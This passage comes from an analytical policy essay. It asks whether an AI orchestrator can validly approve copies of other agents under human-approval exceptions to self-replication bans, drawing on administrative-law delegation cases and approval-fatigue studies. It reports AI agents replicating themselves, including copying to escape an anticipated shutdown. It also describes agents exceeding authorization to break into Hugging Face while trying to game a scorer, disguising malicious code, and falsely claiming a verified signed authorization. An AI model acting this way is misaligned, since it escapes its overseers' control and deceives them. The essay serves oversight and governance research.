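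The distinction between making a decision and signing it applies well to agent software. A can send the message, fill in the log and start the transfer on H's behalf, but if the rule reserves the decision for a human, none of those acts counts as making it.

The British government still thinks that *Adams* was wrong. Parliament retrospectively reversed its effect in section 46 of the *Northern Ireland Troubles (Legacy and Reconciliation) Act 2023*. The government then proposed repealing that section through the *Northern Ireland Troubles (Legacy and Reconciliation) Act 2023 (Remedial) Order 2025*, while putting new clauses with a similar purpose into another bill. Benn (2025), in *The Northern Ireland Troubles Bill*, argued there could be "no real doubt" that Whitelaw would have made the same decision on the same material. The bill has passed its second reading in the House of Lords, according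 to The Irish Times' *Troubles legislation passes second reading in House of Lords despite Conservative amendment* (2026).

Like Benn, A could argue that H would have said yes if asked. The Supreme Court didn't ask what Whitelaw would have done, because the law required him to consider the case and he apparently hadn't. Whether H could cure the defect by approving later is a separate matter.

### Regulators and outsiders

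*Carltona* concerned an official inside the minister's department. American courts distinguish sharply between such subordinates and outsiders, and the main authority is the D.C. Circuit's *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004).

A 1996 law required established local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors. Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national regulator, to decide which parts, considering whether competitors would struggle without them. The FCC left some of these decisions to state regulators. The US Department of Justice's *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. USTA*, a later brief in the same dispute, identifies the parts involved as switches for the mass market and certain dedicated transmission links.

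Stephenson (2023), in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, points out that the law neither allowed nor prohibited this. Stephenson, then a law clerk, recalls finding earlier decisions on the subject a confusing mess. Judge Stephen Williams's opinion replaced them with two presumptions. An agency may subdelegate to its own subordinates if Congress says nothing, but to outsiders only if it can show that Congress authorized it. The court therefore struck down the arrangement with the states.

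Williams gave two reasons for treating outsiders differently from subordinates. An agency remains responsible for what its subordinates do, but it is less clear who is accountable when an outsider decides. Outsiders may also have different goals from the agency's. Both objections apply even to competent outsiders. The state regulators were public bodies with expert staff, and the court still didn't let them make the decision.

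A is hard to classify as a subordinate or an outsider. It looks like a subordinate because it runs in H's session and H can stop it. If A asked another company's model to decide, that model would look more like an outsider. But both of Williams's reasons for distrusting outsiders also apply to A. A doesn't answer for its decisions as an employee does, and H may not know whether it will pursue the goals H intended. An orchestrator might approve a copy because copying would finish the task sooner, much as Claude replaced failing functions in the Bun project to get the code to compile.

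The court did let agencies use outsiders for facts and advice, provided that the agency makes the final decision itself and doesn't merely rubber-stamp a recommendation. By analogy, A could examine B's request, summarise the risks and recommend approval, leaving H to decide. If H then clicked "approve" without reading the summary, A would in effect have made the decision.

### Wiretaps that only named officials could approve

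The closest legal parallel to a ban with an exception for human approval may be the American wiretap statute of 1968. It prohibits most wiretapping but lets federal investigators apply to a judge for permission. They first need approval from the Attorney General or an Assistant Attorney General whom the Attorney General has specially designated. In 1974, the US Supreme Court decided two cases on what happens when someone else approves.

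In *United States v. Giordano*, investigators in Baltimore wanted to tap a suspected drug dealer's telephone. The application named Assistant Attorney General Will Wilson as the official who had authorized it, but neither Wilson nor Attorney General John Mitchell, who was travelling, had reviewed it. Mitchell's executive assistant, Sol Lindenbaum, had approved it, as Mitchell had authorized him to do in such circumstances. Lindenbaum knew how Mitchell had handled earlier requests and was satisfied that he would approve this one.

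The Supreme Court held unanimously that the approval was invalid, and the government couldn't use the evidence from the wiretap. The government had relied on a general law that lets the Attorney General delegate any function to others in the Justice Department. The Court found that the wiretap statute overrode that law by naming who could approve. Congress wanted a senior official to exercise mature judgement before investigators used such an intrusive power. The Court also cited a statement in a Senate report that, if abuses occurred, "the lines of responsibility lead to an identifiable person".

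One of the wiretaps in *United States v. Chavez* had the opposite defect. Mitchell had approved it personally, but the application and the judge's order named Wilson. The Court voted five to four to let prosecutors use the evidence, because an official with the power to approve the wiretap had in fact approved it.

Lindenbaum was in a stronger position than A. He was a senior lawyer, he had Mitchell's express permission, and he gave approval because he predicted from Mitchell's past decisions that Mitchell would approve. A language model that has read H's earlier messages might also predict H's answer accurately. *Giordano* suggests that if a rule requires a particular person to decide, a good prediction of that person's approval is no substitute, even when the person has given permission to act on it.

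If H approved B's copy but the software logged A as the approver, *Chavez* suggests that the approval should stand. If A approved it but the software logged H, the case looks like *Giordano*, and the record wouldn't make the approval valid.

### Applying the cases to A's yes

The courts repeatedly consider whether anyone permitted the subdelegation, how much judgement it involved, how serious the power was and who would answer for its use. The workload of the person originally given the power also matters, though mainly as evidence of what the rule's makers intended.

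H did not give A permission to approve the copying of weights, and H's silence is weak evidence of permission. Even explicit permission might not be enough. Mitchell gave Lindenbaum explicit permission, but it had no effect because the statute did not let Mitchell delegate the decision to him. Likewise, H could not delegate to A under a replication rule that requires a human to decide on each copy, but might be able to under one that requires only that permission begin with a human.

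A's answer also required judgement. H's instructions did not cover B's question, so A had to consider whether the copy was necessary, whether the server was safe and whether anyone could later delete the copy. Posting a contract is a much more routine act, and starting another subagent to check one more file, within a limit H has set, is closer to that.

The two kinds of replication also differ in seriousness and workload. The developer can still stop a new instance, and an orchestrator may start hundreds in a day, so Lord Greene's argument about busy ministers has some force for new instances. Copied weights may be out of the developer's reach, but requests to copy them should be much rarer, so H could consider each one, as Rees considered each detention order.

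The result depends heavily on what H wrote at the start:

| H's instruction | A's role when B asks to copy its weights | Has a human approved B's copy? |
|---|---|---|
| "Finish this software task" | A has no role in approving copies | No |
| "Start as many agents as you need" | At most a delegate for starting instances | No, because the instruction doesn't extend to copying weights |
| "Decide whether any agent may copy its weights" | Delegate, with express permission | Only if the rule lets a human hand the decision to an AI system |
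| "B may copy its weights once, to this server, by Friday" | Instrument | Yes, within those limits |

The real dispute is over the third row. The red-line texts that require a human to approve don't settle it, because none of them addresses delegation. The case law suggests reading such a requirement strictly when the power is grave and the text specifies who must approve. However, "a human" is much less specific than "the Attorney General", so the comparison with *Giordano* is good but not conclusive.

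### An approver that cannot answer for its choice

A more basic objection to treating A as a delegate is that everyone who exercised delegated power in these cases was a person, or a body of people, who could be held accountable for its use. A department can discipline an official, voters can remove a minister, and a principal can sue an agent. A holds no office, owns nothing and may cease to exist when the session ends, perhaps before anyone discovers the copy. RedMonk's *IANAL Agent Edition* (2024), a technology analyst's post about the legal status of AI agents, reproduces a slide attributed to an IBM presentation from the 1970s, which argues that because "a computer can never be held accountable", it must never make a management decision.

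Supporters of delegation can reply that H is accountable, so A doesn't have to be. The law already attributes the acts of tools to their users, which is how H might owe rent for B's server. Similarly, under *Carltona*, a minister answers for decisions that the minister never saw. If H answers for A's approval, an identifiable person is responsible, which is what Congress wanted when it named the officials who could approve wiretaps.

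This reply deals well with liability, since someone should pay for the damage B's copy does and H is a better candidate than A. But H can be liable without having approved the copy. An employer may have to pay when a delivery driver hits a parked car, but that doesn't mean the employer approved the collision.

Attribution would also count too many copies as approved. Suppose B copies itself without asking anyone. B is H's tool just as A is, so if using a tool meant approving whatever it does, H would have approved this copy too. Every copy made by an agent working for a human would then have human approval, and the requirement would rule out only copies made by systems that work for nobody.

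*Carltona* avoids this problem because a human, the assistant secretary, considered the requisition, and the law treated that person's judgement as the minister's. In B's case no human considered the copy, so treating A's answer as H's would credit H with a decision that no human had made. In *Pintarich*, the tax office had sent its letter in the Deputy Commissioner's name, and the majority still found that there was no decision.

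The reply is stronger when H has expressly told A to decide. H has then chosen who should judge copying requests, and can fairly be held responsible for choosing badly, as Lord Greene's minister would be for choosing too junior an official. A legislature might accept that and model a replication law on the Australian business names statute, letting a program approve copies and requiring a named person to answer for each approval. The law would still have to specify who that person is when H's employer runs the program, another company supplies the model and a third rents out the server.

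## What have chains of AI agents done with one human permission?

Most evidence about AI systems creating other AI systems comes from tests in which a researcher ordered the copying. These tests measure ability and show little about approval, because the researcher approves the copying before the test begins. But some tests ran for several generations, and in those, the later copies acted on an order that another AI system had passed to them.

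### Copying to order at Fudan University

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested two models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. They gave each model software for running commands, told it to replicate itself as a running instance on the same machine, and then left it alone. A trial succeeded only if it ended with a second system running independently of the first. In ten trials each, Qwen succeeded nine times and Llama five, and neither ever refused.

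The researchers had ordered the copies, but the systems chose some steps that were not in the order. Systems that got stuck sometimes killed other processes or rebooted the machine. In one failed trial, a system suspected a conflict and shut down the server running its own model.

To test chains of replication, the researchers told the first system to copy itself and then tell the copy to do the same. Both models managed this, although the paper presents it as a case study, not a success rate. The first system started the second and sent it a one-line order to replicate, which the second acted on without hearing from any human.

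The humans' original order included both copies, so the first system was still only passing on their decision, not approving a copy itself. It told the second system to replicate but not to send the order any further, so the instruction ended where the humans had intended.

In another scenario, the researchers imagined a bad actor who adds a few lines of code instructing the system to replicate before it stops whenever it receives a shutdown signal. The system did so, and the new copy contained the same lines. Whoever wrote the code had in effect approved every copy that a shutdown would ever trigger, but the person shutting the system down wanted none. A rule that requires only that some human approved would allow these copies.

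### The 2025 follow-up and copying without an order

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 32 systems. Each had to move its weights and software to a separate virtual machine and start a working copy there. Eleven succeeded at least once in ten trials. The two best succeeded seven times, and a model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded three times.

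The "no human intervention" in the title refers to what happened after the experiment began. In their message, the researchers ordered the copying, named the destination and included the login details the system needed to obtain the new machine. They had explicitly approved the copying and had arguably also given the "assistance" that the Beijing statement on red lines requires.

The best argument for saying that these systems crossed a red line, odd as that may seem, is that the Beijing statement covers what a system is "able to" do. In the 2024 tests, humans contributed only a line of text after setting up the machine, and the system could not check who had written it. If orchestrator A had sent the same line, the system would presumably have obeyed A too, as the second system in the chain obeyed the first.

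Pan and colleagues also report cases in which systems copied themselves without being ordered to. In a scenario they constructed, a system working on an unrelated task found signs that humans intended to shut it down and, without approval from any human or AI system, copied itself to another machine so that it could continue. These cases show that unapproved copying can happen in a setting designed to bring it out, but they are poor evidence of how often it would happen elsewhere.

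*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tests a more ordinary situation, in which agents are given operational goals, such as balancing the load between machines or keeping a service running, in an environment resembling a company's real systems. It tracks whether an agent decides to replicate and how many copies it makes. A person who asks an agent to keep a service running has arguably permitted a second copy when the first is overloaded. It's much less clear that they have permitted ten copies, or one outside the company's systems.

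### Longer chains in later tests

In April 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced RepliBench, a set of tests that breaks replication into parts, such as obtaining computing power, copying a model onto it and keeping access. AISI tested seven leading models and found that they could not yet do every part. They were good at navigating cloud providers' websites but struggled to copy themselves onto rented machines and stay there. The Recursive Replication task checks whether an agent can deploy copies across a network and whether a copy can then do the same. AISI doesn't claim that a model able to do all the separate tasks could necessarily replicate from start to finish.

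In May 2026, the research group Palisade Research reported a complete chain in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Agents broke into test machines through flaws in web applications, installed a model there and started it. A human wrote the prompt and started the first agent. That agent started a copy on a second machine, and the process continued for three hops without further human involvement. At every hop, the agent found the application it was meant to attack in 96 to 100% of the runs in which the model didn't refuse.

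The agents stayed within the permission, since Palisade had asked for the break-ins and ran them in an isolated environment. They had some choice over how to get the weights. Most copied the weights from the machine they were running on, but a few found that the same model was publicly available and downloaded it instead.

Each agent in Palisade's full chain forwarded the original prompt to its copy, so every copy received the same order as the first agent, and nothing in the handover brought the chain closer to an end. In the Fudan chain, the second system received a smaller order than the first, with nothing left to pass on.

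The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Palisade also built a simulator to extrapolate from its results. In the simulation, with unlimited targets, Anthropic's Opus model produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, all from one human order. Palisade presents this as an upper limit. The test machines had weak defences, and the researchers had told the agents which machines to attack.

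Palisade's summary, *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate*, gives success rates of 81% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 33% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Both models were installing Qwen rather than themselves, so the proposed bans on AI systems making "copies of themselves" would not clearly cover the most successful agents in the study. Qwen models copying their own weights succeeded in 6 to 33% of attempts, depending on the model and the type of flaw.

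### Who started the agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone ordering them to. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn a known software flaw into a working break-in. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR employees and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research wrote it after six days at OpenAI's offices.

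According to METR, OpenAI's researchers themselves launched the agents. After a security problem interrupted its experiments, OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July, and the researchers started tens of thousands of agents in parallel. OpenAI had the exact number removed from the published account.

Each agent had permission to attack only the program assigned to it, using only the flaw named in its task, and was supposed to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from this group.

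Agents that couldn't solve their tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some noticed that they could leave notes for other agents in a shared store of software packages, which they then used as a message board. They did this with the access OpenAI had given them for installing software. As with permission to start subagents, the system let them do more than anyone had decided to allow.

About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They came to think Hugging Face might hold clues to how OpenAI scored the test. About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face's systems, using flaws in its software and login details they had found exposed on the internet.

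This was plainly outside the permission, and many of the agents recognised that. One wrote in its reasoning that "the user only authorizes target server", not Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and it continued. A few declined to join or limited what they did, but METR found that ethical concerns rarely made a difference.

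A rule requiring a human to approve the start of every agent would not have prevented any of this. OpenAI's researchers had launched all the agents, so a human had approved each start, provided that launching a batch counts as approving every agent in it. But the researchers hadn't approved the agents working together. OpenAI found that agents had been exchanging notes since May, but the leaders handling the earlier security problem did not know about the message board. The people who approved the restart were probably picturing thousands of separate agents.

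### Orders and approvals on the message board

The agents didn't start one another, but they did delegate work in a chain. An agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 set up the board. About ten hours later, a second agent with the same task and a larger computing budget introduced itself, and the first agent gave it its notes so that it could take over the research. The second agent then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, many of which passed on parts of the work. METR found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments that came directly or indirectly from the second agent.

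No human took part in this chain, and OpenAI had not authorized the coordinator to assign work to anyone. METR suggests that agents may have taken the messages as instructions, partly because OpenAI had trained the models to collaborate in other settings. OpenAI also thinks this training encouraged agents to collaborate without permission.

Assignments explain only part of the attack, because most agents had a motive of their own and didn't need an order. METR used AI agents to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. For 97 of them, the reasons included getting information about the scorer or access to it, while only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, but the difference is large.

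Agents relied more clearly on one another's permission for particular steps. They developed messages such as GO, HOLD and VETO to coordinate risky actions. One agent found credentials for a cloud service, noted that no HOLD applied and that the board did not prohibit using them, and concluded that it could check what they gave access to. Another announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Both agents treated silence as approval instead of requiring explicit approval.

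Agents also gave explicit approval. Some experiments required an agent to risk wrecking its own task to benefit the others. The authorizing agent agreed to one such experiment on condition that the volunteer accepted "permadeath". The volunteer noted in its reasoning that it had an "explicit yes" and decided to proceed.

After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages to prove who sent them. METR counted at least 19 agents that published keys for this purpose and 429 signed messages. It also found an agent that considered checking a signature, ran the script without doing so, and then reported that it had acted on signed authorization. A signature could show which agent sent a message, but not that the sender had the power to approve, because no human had given any of the agents that power.

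At least once, an agent dropped a plan because another agent refused permission. An agent with access to someone else's email account asked the board whether it could write to a researcher for access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, meaning manipulation of a person to get around security. The first agent's reasoning names the vetoing agent as 38148C. That agent objected to misleading a researcher by email, but it appears to have helped break into Hugging Face, the company that hosted the researcher's data, by finding login details and an early way to extract files from its servers.

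Agents rarely considered consulting a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought of alerting people to the misconduct and found between three and six real examples. None of those agents told a person. One reasoned that there was no user to notify, and some raised their concerns on the message board instead. An agent that needs approval and has no obvious way to reach a human may accept an answer from whichever agent replies.

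### How instructions changed as agents passed them on

The agents in the replication tests passed on their orders accurately, but those orders were short or could be forwarded in full. In an ordinary software task, A has to decide which of H's limits are relevant to each subagent, which is harder.

The Hugging Face incident shows that a limit can fail to restrain agents even when every agent has been told about it. Each agent's instructions said that it would fail if it used anything other than the intended flaw. The agents discussed this rule at length, but mostly as an obstacle. They concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in other ways.

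That conclusion was wrong. METR believes that OpenAI used no such check, and that the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had worked out within hours of setting up the board. But the agent that founded the board told its successor that the scorer was strict, and the successor organised hundreds of agents to find a way around it. So the agents handed down both the limit and a false belief about how OpenAI enforced it, and the false belief affected their actions more.

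A third chain appears in METR's own investigation. The three investigators had too many transcripts to read, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents often managed large trees of subagents. Humans started the top-level agents and approved the analysis, while agents started the subagents.

METR did not notice any of these agents lying, though it cautions that it might have missed this. The agents made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two datasets. In total, the agents produced well over a thousand pages, far more than three people could check in the time available. The analysis agents seem to have stayed within their permission, but the investigators had to accept many results that no human had verified.

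### AI systems as approvers

On the message board, an agent seeking approval was usually asking another instance of its own model. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. This kind of approval is weak protection against shared faults. For example, if the model tends to treat an impossible task as a reason to break rules, the approver is likely to have the same tendency.

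Using a different model doesn't necessarily solve this. According to METR, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of whichever agent's transcript it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The first analysis agent failed to make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR then asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and that agent treated the message board's approval as a reason to be less concerned, even though the agents who gave it had no authority.

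OpenAI presents better evidence for AI review. Its coding product, Codex, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model examines actions that need elevated permissions before they run, and can block them or ask the user to confirm them. OpenAI did not use auto-review in the July tests. It later ran auto-review on records of the attack and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

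The two findings are compatible. Auto-review judges one proposed action at a time, while METR's agents had to summarise transcripts that were often millions of words or word fragments long, which gave them more opportunity to accept another agent's excuses. OpenAI's result is also preliminary, and OpenAI sells the product. A reviewer that flagged every action would have done even better on those records, so the result means little without the rate at which Auto-review flags harmless actions.

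Auto-review is also a narrower role than the one A took when it approved B's copy. A reviewer that can only block an action or refer it to a human adds a check to existing authority, whereas A's approval was supposed to replace the human's decision. The reviewer's mistakes matter most when it allows something a human would have stopped.

None of these cases tests what happens when a person expressly tells an AI system to decide which agents may copy themselves. In the replication tests, humans had already ordered the copies. In July, the agents approved break-ins and experiments, but nobody had given them the power to approve anything. The records of approval are also incomplete. METR could trace almost every message on the board to the agent that wrote it. But to find out whether the recipient took a message as permission, METR had to interpret the recipient's reasoning, and it relied on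 AI agents for most of that work.

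## Does every copy need its own human approval?

Engineer H approved orchestrator A, and 1,110 more agents followed. A ban that exempts human-approved copying could treat those agents in at least three ways. Under an *every-step rule*, a person must approve each copy. Under a *root rule*, H's approval covers every copy that descends from it. Under an *important-steps rule*, agents may start ordinary subagents on H's approval, but a person must approve any action that would make the chain much more capable or much harder to stop.

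### The case for each rule

The every-step rule can catch mistakes before they multiply. Without it, an agent in A's first layer that should never have existed would have 110 descendants. A person who decides at each step also knows what the chain has done so far, which nobody could know at the start. The rule also limits the chain's speed. Someone who spends 30 seconds on each request can approve at most 960 copies in an eight-hour day, and the copying stops if that person stops answering.

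The Beijing statement and the Global Call can be read as requiring human approval at every step, though their wording doesn't require that reading. Among current products, OpenAI's Codex comes fairly close to an every-step rule, at least for starting instances. OpenAI's *Subagents* says that Codex starts subagents only when the user explicitly asks, and that by default those subagents can't start others. Each subagent therefore comes directly from a human request, though one request can cover several, as in OpenAI's example of a user asking for an agent for each of six points in a code review. OpenAI gives cost, delay and predictability as its reasons for the limit, and doesn't mention replication.

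The root rule puts the human decision where a person is best placed to make it. H knows what the project is for and is accountable for it, but has little idea whether the 700th agent needs a helper. Users also seem to think harder about plans than about single steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of its requests for permission to act. Part of that gap must be because most of the requests are harmless.

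*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes something close to a root rule, in which an agent's authority should trace back to a human or an organisation and narrow each time one agent passes it to another. It also argues that a proposed method of asking people for consent can't keep pace with autonomous agents. The paper is about access to computer systems, so applying the idea to replication is only an interpretation. It found no standard in use for verifying a chain of several steps, which is a problem for a rule that depends on tracing copies back to H.

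The important-steps rule saves human attention for decisions that are hard to reverse. For replication, the obvious candidates are copying the weights, leaving the developer's servers, starting a more capable system and granting the power to approve. Copying the weights or leaving the servers can put a copy beyond the developer's control, and H knows little about how a more capable system would behave. An agent with the power to approve could approve all the other steps without scrutinizing them.

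Some toolmakers already apply this rule to other actions. Cubeo AI makes a product that runs teams of agents, and its documentation, *Subagent approvals*, advises customers to require approval when a subagent uses destructive tools, but not when the subagent is called. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing that always prompts the user before an agent submits a workflow, even if the user has turned off routine prompts. The nearest equivalent in legislation is ControlAI's draft bill, which would require a person's approval before "each material stage" of automated AI research.

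Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that requiring humans to approve every action an agent takes would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". It proposes asking instead whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively. The argument is not specific to replication, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in it because it sells an agent that is more useful when it interrupts less. But the paper's test supports a stricter rule for copying weights than for starting instances.

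### Nine hours of approvals

Suppose H spends 30 seconds on each request, enough to read a short prompt but not to investigate anything. H would need 9 hours 15 minutes to approve 1,110 copies one at a time. The copies have 111 parents: A, its ten subagents and the hundred below them. If each parent asks once for its batch of ten, H would need about 56 minutes.

| Rule | Further requests to H for the 1,110 agents | H's time | When B wants to copy its weights |
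|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, one copy at a time | 1,110 | 9 hours 15 minutes | H must decide |
| Every step, in batches of ten | 111 | About 56 minutes | H must decide |
| Root approval | None | None | A's yes is enough, if H's approval of A covers everything that descends from it |
| Important steps | None | None | H must decide |

Batching saves less time if H reviews each batch carefully, because its ten agents may have ten different tasks. At two minutes a batch, the total rises to 3 hours 42 minutes. The agents also have to wait. In Cubeo AI's product, an agent whose subagent needs approval can't continue until a person responds, so a branch of the tree could sit idle while H is away.

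Both versions of the every-step rule become impractical for deeper chains. H would need 926 hours, or about 23 working weeks, to individually approve the 111,110 agents in a five-layer tree. Approving them in batches of ten would still take 93 hours. A company could divide the requests among several people, but each would see only part of the tree.

### Letting AI systems approve instead

If AI systems approve the copies and each approval is right 99% of the time, about 11 of the 1,110 are wrong. An agent at the bottom of the tree depends on three approvals, one in each layer. The chance that all three are right is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97%. Including agents whose own approval was right but that descend from a wrong one, about 32 of the 1,110 depend on at least one mistake.

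A 99% success rate can also mean very little. If 11 of the 1,110 requests deserve refusal, an approver that agrees to everything is right 99% of the time but stops none of those 11. The share of bad requests an approver catches is a more useful measure.

The 97% figure assumes that the three approvals are independent. Approvers running on the same model share its weights and therefore its weaknesses. They may also work from the same faulty account of the task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that, inside a subagent's session, the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the task looks fully authorized. If A has misunderstood H, every approver below A may act on the same misunderstanding.

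There is good evidence that copies of a model make the same mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures this on Fermi problems, which call for rough numerical estimates. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for answers from different models. By the usual formula, *n* answers whose errors have correlation *ρ* are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent answers, so thirty answers from one model are worth about 1.1.

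Those models were small, and they were making estimates rather than judging requests. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Three copies of one model misjudged a teammate together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Difficult cases and ordinary inaccuracy explained the joint failures of two smaller models, but copies of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 failed together 1.66 times as often as those factors predicted.

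Switching to another model should help, but perhaps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. The study of Fermi problems found no clear difference between models of the same family and others, so the advantage of changing developers is uncertain.

Correlation doesn't change the expected number of wrong approvals, which remains about 11. It even helps a single path, because if its three approvals were always right or wrong together, all three would be right 99% of the time, not 97%. But the errors would be clustered. In the extreme case, where all 1,110 approvals were right or wrong together, there would be a 1% chance that every one was wrong.

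A second opinion loses most of its value when approvers tend to make the same mistakes. If three approvers each let through 1% of bad requests, a bad request would get past all three one time in a million when their errors are independent, and one time in a hundred when they always agree.

An agent reviewing its own proposal may be worse still. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models judged an action more leniently when it appeared as their own earlier turn in a conversation than when a user presented it in a new conversation. Just telling a model that the action came from the same model didn't have this effect. So A is probably a poor judge of the ten agents it has just proposed to start, and a new instance of the same model would be somewhat better.

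### How people handle repeated requests

People don't keep reading permission requests carefully for long. Anthropic's February 2026 research on agent autonomy covers a period when Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval for every action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%.

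Anthropic doesn't interpret this as simple neglect, because experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving steps in advance to watching the work and stopping it when it went wrong. That is sensible for software, which people can test and usually repair, but less suitable for copying weights, because an interruption may come after the copy has been made.

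*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that people may also give repeated approval out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, provides some support for this. The user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of the reports. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect of the command clear.

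To test attention directly, Anthropic later hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's AI reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

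At 30 seconds a request, H would reach the fiftieth prompt after 25 minutes, with 1,060 left. If 11 requests deserved refusal and H performed like the average tester, H would approve nine or ten of them, while the AI reviewer would approve about one.

The comparison probably overstates the AI reviewer's advantage. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose, and Anthropic was testing a feature it wanted to make the default. A request to copy a model might also be easier to notice than one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones. Still, the gap is far too large to assume that an approver is safer just because they are human.

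Asking people for approval less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group was asked to approve each action, another relied on an AI reviewer, and a third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

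The group with rules faced about 11 prompts instead of 18, but its blocking rate for excessive actions was 20 percentage points below that of the group that reviewed everything individually, and 14.5 points below the AI reviewer's. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then usually said yes. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, a person had approved 133 at the time. Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so the result doesn't show why people were more lenient. But it suggests that sending H fewer requests may not be enough to make an important-steps rule work.

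### AI approvers in current products

Claude Code now has an AI system approve subagents by default. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, new interactive sessions start in "auto mode", and asking the user about each action is now optional. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reads a subagent's task before the subagent starts, checks the subagent's actions except routine ones such as reading files, and reviews the work at the end. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

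Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. When the orchestrator delegates a task to a subagent, the classifier also checks that task, because at that point it can still distinguish the orchestrator's choice from the user's request.

This check is weakest at judging how much the user has approved. In Anthropic's test of an earlier version, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user approved. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as covering the action. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. The sample is small, but reading too much into H's words is the error that would matter in a delegation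 chain.

In Codex's auto-review mode, the AI reviewer reviews only actions outside the *sandbox*, a restricted area of the computer where the main agent may work freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. Of these, 720 needed review, and the reviewer approved 713. The main agent found another way forward after four of the seven refusals, so a person had to decide on only three actions. Under manual approval, a person would have had to decide on all 720.

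On artificial tests of overeager behaviour, the reviewer refused 90.3% of the actions it should have refused. Trębacz and colleagues warn that people have misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that it isn't meant to catch a model that hides its intentions. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that a similar reviewer in the coding program Cursor blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption.

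If H chose one of these modes, the reviewer's approvals could count as H's under a root rule, but they would not count at all under an every-step rule. Claude Code's treatment of data leaving the user's systems is closer to an important-steps rule. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally. A's approval would make no difference if the classifier flagged B's transfer of the weights as such a case.

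A replication rule could block copying by default when no person is available to approve it. Two coding agents already treat other actions this way. In Codex, an action that needs new approval fails if there is no way to ask the user. Claude Code refuses such actions when it runs in manual mode without a user, unless someone has arranged for approval in advance.

### Approval as a formality

The evidence on attention is a serious objection to the every-step rule. By the thousandth request, H may be clicking "approve" without reviewing it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if human approvals at banks and similar firms are a formality, the agent is more autonomous than the firm claims in its policy. ControlAI's draft would go further by disregarding human participation that is "nominal or perfunctory".

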